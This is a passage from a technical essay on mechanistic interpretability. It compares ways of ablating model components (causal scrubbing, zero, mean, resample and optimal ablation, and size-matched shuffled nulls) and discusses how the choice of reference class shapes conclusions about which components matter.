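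Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis. Chan and colleagues used it on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and found support for their high-level account of the model but not for some of the account's details. In tests on artificial programs with known workings, researchers compared all 24 orders in which a program might add four digits. The true order gave a squared error of 0 and more seriously mistaken orders generally gave larger errors, while shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2.

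The same researchers also found false hypotheses that passed because errors cancelled across inputs. In one case, the task was to add a list of numbers whose last entry was always 1 or −1. The program returned the correct sum plus 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last number, so causal scrubbing replaced that number at random.

| Last number and its replacement | Share of cases | Error after replacement |
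|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 replaced by −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 replaced by 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The reference class is homogeneous for the average error but not for individual answers. If we measure how much each error changes and then average, we get 1 rather than 0, which shows that the hypothesis is false. We could also look for the worst replacement the hypothesis permits. Always inserting 1 raises the average error to 3.

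Chan and colleagues compared averages because some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and a hypothesis that had to reproduce every individual output would have to explain the noise too. By that standard, even an untrained network with random weights would need an explanation. This is a fair reason to use the average to measure how well a hypothesis explains the loss. But the average is an unreliable test of whether a component is necessary, since a component can matter on every input while its effects cancel out in the average.

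A hypothesis can also score highly because it permits few replacements. If the hypothesis is that a component represents the entire input, each input is alone in its reference class, which is the narrowest class possible, and the test changes nothing. Readers therefore need to know which replacements produced a score to interpret it.

The hypothesis also doesn't determine every detail of the sampling. If four irrelevant activations feed into two important components, they could all come from one input, from two, or from four. *Causal scrubbing* says in an appendix that all three choices are reasonable and test slightly different hypotheses. By default, it uses one random input for each important component. Sampling every activation separately would break up correlations that the model may need, and would make the result depend on how the model is divided into components.

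The choice of dataset $D$ also remains free. The replacement activation for a supposedly irrelevant component comes from an input in $D$, so the test preserves any signal that all inputs in $D$ share. Chan and colleagues accept this, and call a component irrelevant if it carries no useful information about which particular input the model is processing, even if the model relies on the general distribution of its activations. Head A, which outputs 3 on every task prompt, is irrelevant in this sense.

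### No class at all

Zero ablation requires no reference class and uses the same replacement in every study. It also detects signals that a task mean would miss. The blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a part of a model that outputs the same non-zero value on every task input. A proposed circuit that omits this part is likely to score very badly if the missing activations are replaced with zeros, but very well if they are replaced with resampled activations. Only the zeros reveal the missing part, which someone would need to know about to reproduce the behaviour from scratch.

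It is less clear why zero should represent the absence of a component. Suppose we add a constant $c$ to a head's output and subtract $c$ from a bias in the same layer. The changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same. But setting the head's output to zero now has the same effect as setting it to $-c$ in the original model. Zero ablation can therefore give different results for two models that behave identically. Mean and resample ablation don't have this problem, because their replacement values shift by $c$ along with the activations.

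Zero ablation can also strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so Ahmad and colleagues' formula, $2m/\Delta$, gives zero ablation a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. A dose of 1 would leave the activation unchanged, so on the false statement zero ablation doubles the neuron's distance from the midpoint and makes the model more inclined to judge the statement false.

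Zero ablation resembles what Hájek calls "no-theory" theories of probability, though the comparison isn't his. Those theories escape the reference class problem but leave unclear why anyone should rely on the resulting probabilities. Zero ablation similarly escapes the problem but leaves unclear why damage relative to zero should measure importance. The analogy is imperfect because a permissive subjectivist allows many probabilities for Smith, whereas zero ablation gives one definite result. There is also sometimes a good reason to care about zero, such as a plan to delete the head or a model trained with dropout.

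### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation replaces the search for a typical value with a search for the least harmful one. Among the replacements that carry no information about the input, Li and Janson choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a), M(X))\big],$$

the constant with the smallest expected loss relative to the intact model's predictions.

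Their proof that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap extends the earlier argument about resampling. The replacement in a total ablation is independent of the input, so the expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements and can't be lower than the smallest of them. The proof doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input.

Both the constant and the gap depend on $D$. Suppose a duplicate token head outputs 1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, later components respond linearly, and we measure squared error in suitable units. If a share $p$ of the prompts puts the repeated name first, then

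$$a^* = 2p - 1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{optimal}} = 4p(1 - p).$$

With an even mix of prompts, the constant is 0 and the gap is 1. If 90% of prompts put the repeated name first, the constant is 0.8 and the gap falls to 0.36. If all of them do, the constant is 1 and the head looks unnecessary.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing units from networks, makes the connection with ordinary means clearer. It approximates the loss around each original activation by a quadratic curve. Let $a_s$ be a unit's activation on input $s$, and let $g_s$ and $h_s$ be the slope and curvature of the loss there. As long as the total curvature is positive, the best constant is

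$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

Li and Janson measure loss against the model's own predictions, so the loss is lowest at the original activation and the slope $g_s$ is zero. The best constant is then the mean of the unit's activations, weighted by curvature. Suppose a unit outputs 2 on nine prompts with a curvature of 1, and 10 on a tenth prompt with a curvature of 9. The ordinary mean is 2.8, but the best constant is 6 because the model is more sensitive to the unit on the tenth prompt. In this approximation, optimal ablation is mean ablation over the task prompts with unequal weights, and researchers still have to choose which prompts to include.

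Without the approximation, no such formula exists. Li and Janson start from the task mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The best constants also depend on what else the researcher ablates, so a circuit search that tries one connection at a time would have to refit them for every candidate. Li and Janson call this refitting intractable for ACDC and use search methods that learn the circuit and the constants together.

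Li and Janson support optimal ablation partly by comparing the circuits it finds with earlier researchers' hand-built ones. For indirect object identification, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built one. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuits probably contain the important components, so the methods under which they do so poorly must be measuring a lot of spoofing. This is plausible, but it takes the hand-built circuits as a standard. Wang and colleagues developed theirs using counterfactual prompts, and they might have included different heads if they had used a different ablation.

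### Several classes side by side

Researchers can report results for several reference classes instead of searching for a single right one, and how the results disagree can be more informative than any one of them. The hypothetical head A looked necessary with the counterfactual mean but not with the task mean, so it carries a signal that every task prompt has and the counterfactual prompts lack. Head B looked necessary only with the general-text mean, so its signal is common to both sets of prompts and rare elsewhere.

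If ablating a head instead causes similar, large damage with all three means, most of the damage probably comes from losing what varies among the task prompts. Agreement makes it less likely that the conclusion depends on how these classes differ, though a fourth class could still lead to a different one. Agreement that a head is unnecessary is even weaker evidence, because backup heads can compensate under every class.

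Agreement across reference classes is also stronger evidence when the classes differ more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that take over when another head fails, reports that its ranking of GPT-2 small's heads was stable across replacement with zeros, means, resampled activations and random values from a matching normal distribution. But apart from the zeros, every replacement came from the same 96 task prompts, pooled over all token positions, so the test involved only one reference class. A simpler ranking, from ablating heads one at a time, was less stable, scoring 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled activations and 0.75 with means.

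Two classes can also disagree because one of them simply changes the activation more. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, propose a control for the size of the change. They studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another way of passing information along a sequence. If a block outputs $x$ and its reference mean is $\bar{x}$, mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to that output. Their size-matched null adds the same numbers in a different order:

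$$\text{mean ablation: } x + \Delta = \bar{x}, \qquad \text{null: } x + \Pi\Delta,$$

where $\Pi$ shuffles the coordinates. The two changes have the same length and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one has no systematic relation to what the block computed. If both do equal damage, the model may simply be sensitive to any change of that size there.

In one version of MambaVision, mean-ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes did almost the same damage, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to 0.016 points. The test can detect a difference when there is one, since some real ablations in DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, did up to 4.2 points more damage than their shuffled versions. The small difference in MambaVision partly reflects how little damage ablating its blocks does. Relative to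 that damage, the differences were about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only model.

Kousar and Zia took their means from a single set of 256 images, so they didn't compare reference classes. But one could compute a separate null for each class:

$$C_R = \text{damage from } (x + \Delta_R) - \text{damage from } (x + \Pi\Delta_R), \qquad \Delta_R = \mu_R - x.$$

If the general-text mean did more damage than the counterfactual mean, but $C_R$ was about the same for both, the size of the change would probably explain the difference. If $C_R$ also differed, the direction of the change would matter too. This seems to be a usable control for attention heads and MLP layers, though Kousar and Zia tested it on image classifiers, not on the language models that most ablation studies examine.

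Shuffling coordinates to build the null can put a large value into a coordinate that is normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps each coordinate's size but leaves about half of the coordinates the same as in the real ablation. Neither version suits a single neuron well, since there is only one number to shuffle or flip.

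Tests of sufficiency, which ablate many components together, need a different null. Ablating all six attention blocks in the same version of MambaVision lowered performance by 20.6 points. Shuffling each block's change separately lowered it by 4.2 points, but applying one shuffle to all the blocks in a stage lowered it by 7.8, because changes that pointed in similar directions still added up. Separate shuffles would have overstated how much of the damage came from losing the blocks' content.

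No version of the null can detect a signal that the reference class preserves. Replacing head A's activation with the task mean leaves it unchanged, so $\Delta_R$ and every shuffled copy of it are zero. The real ablation and the null then give the same result, even though the model depends on the head's output in every task prompt.
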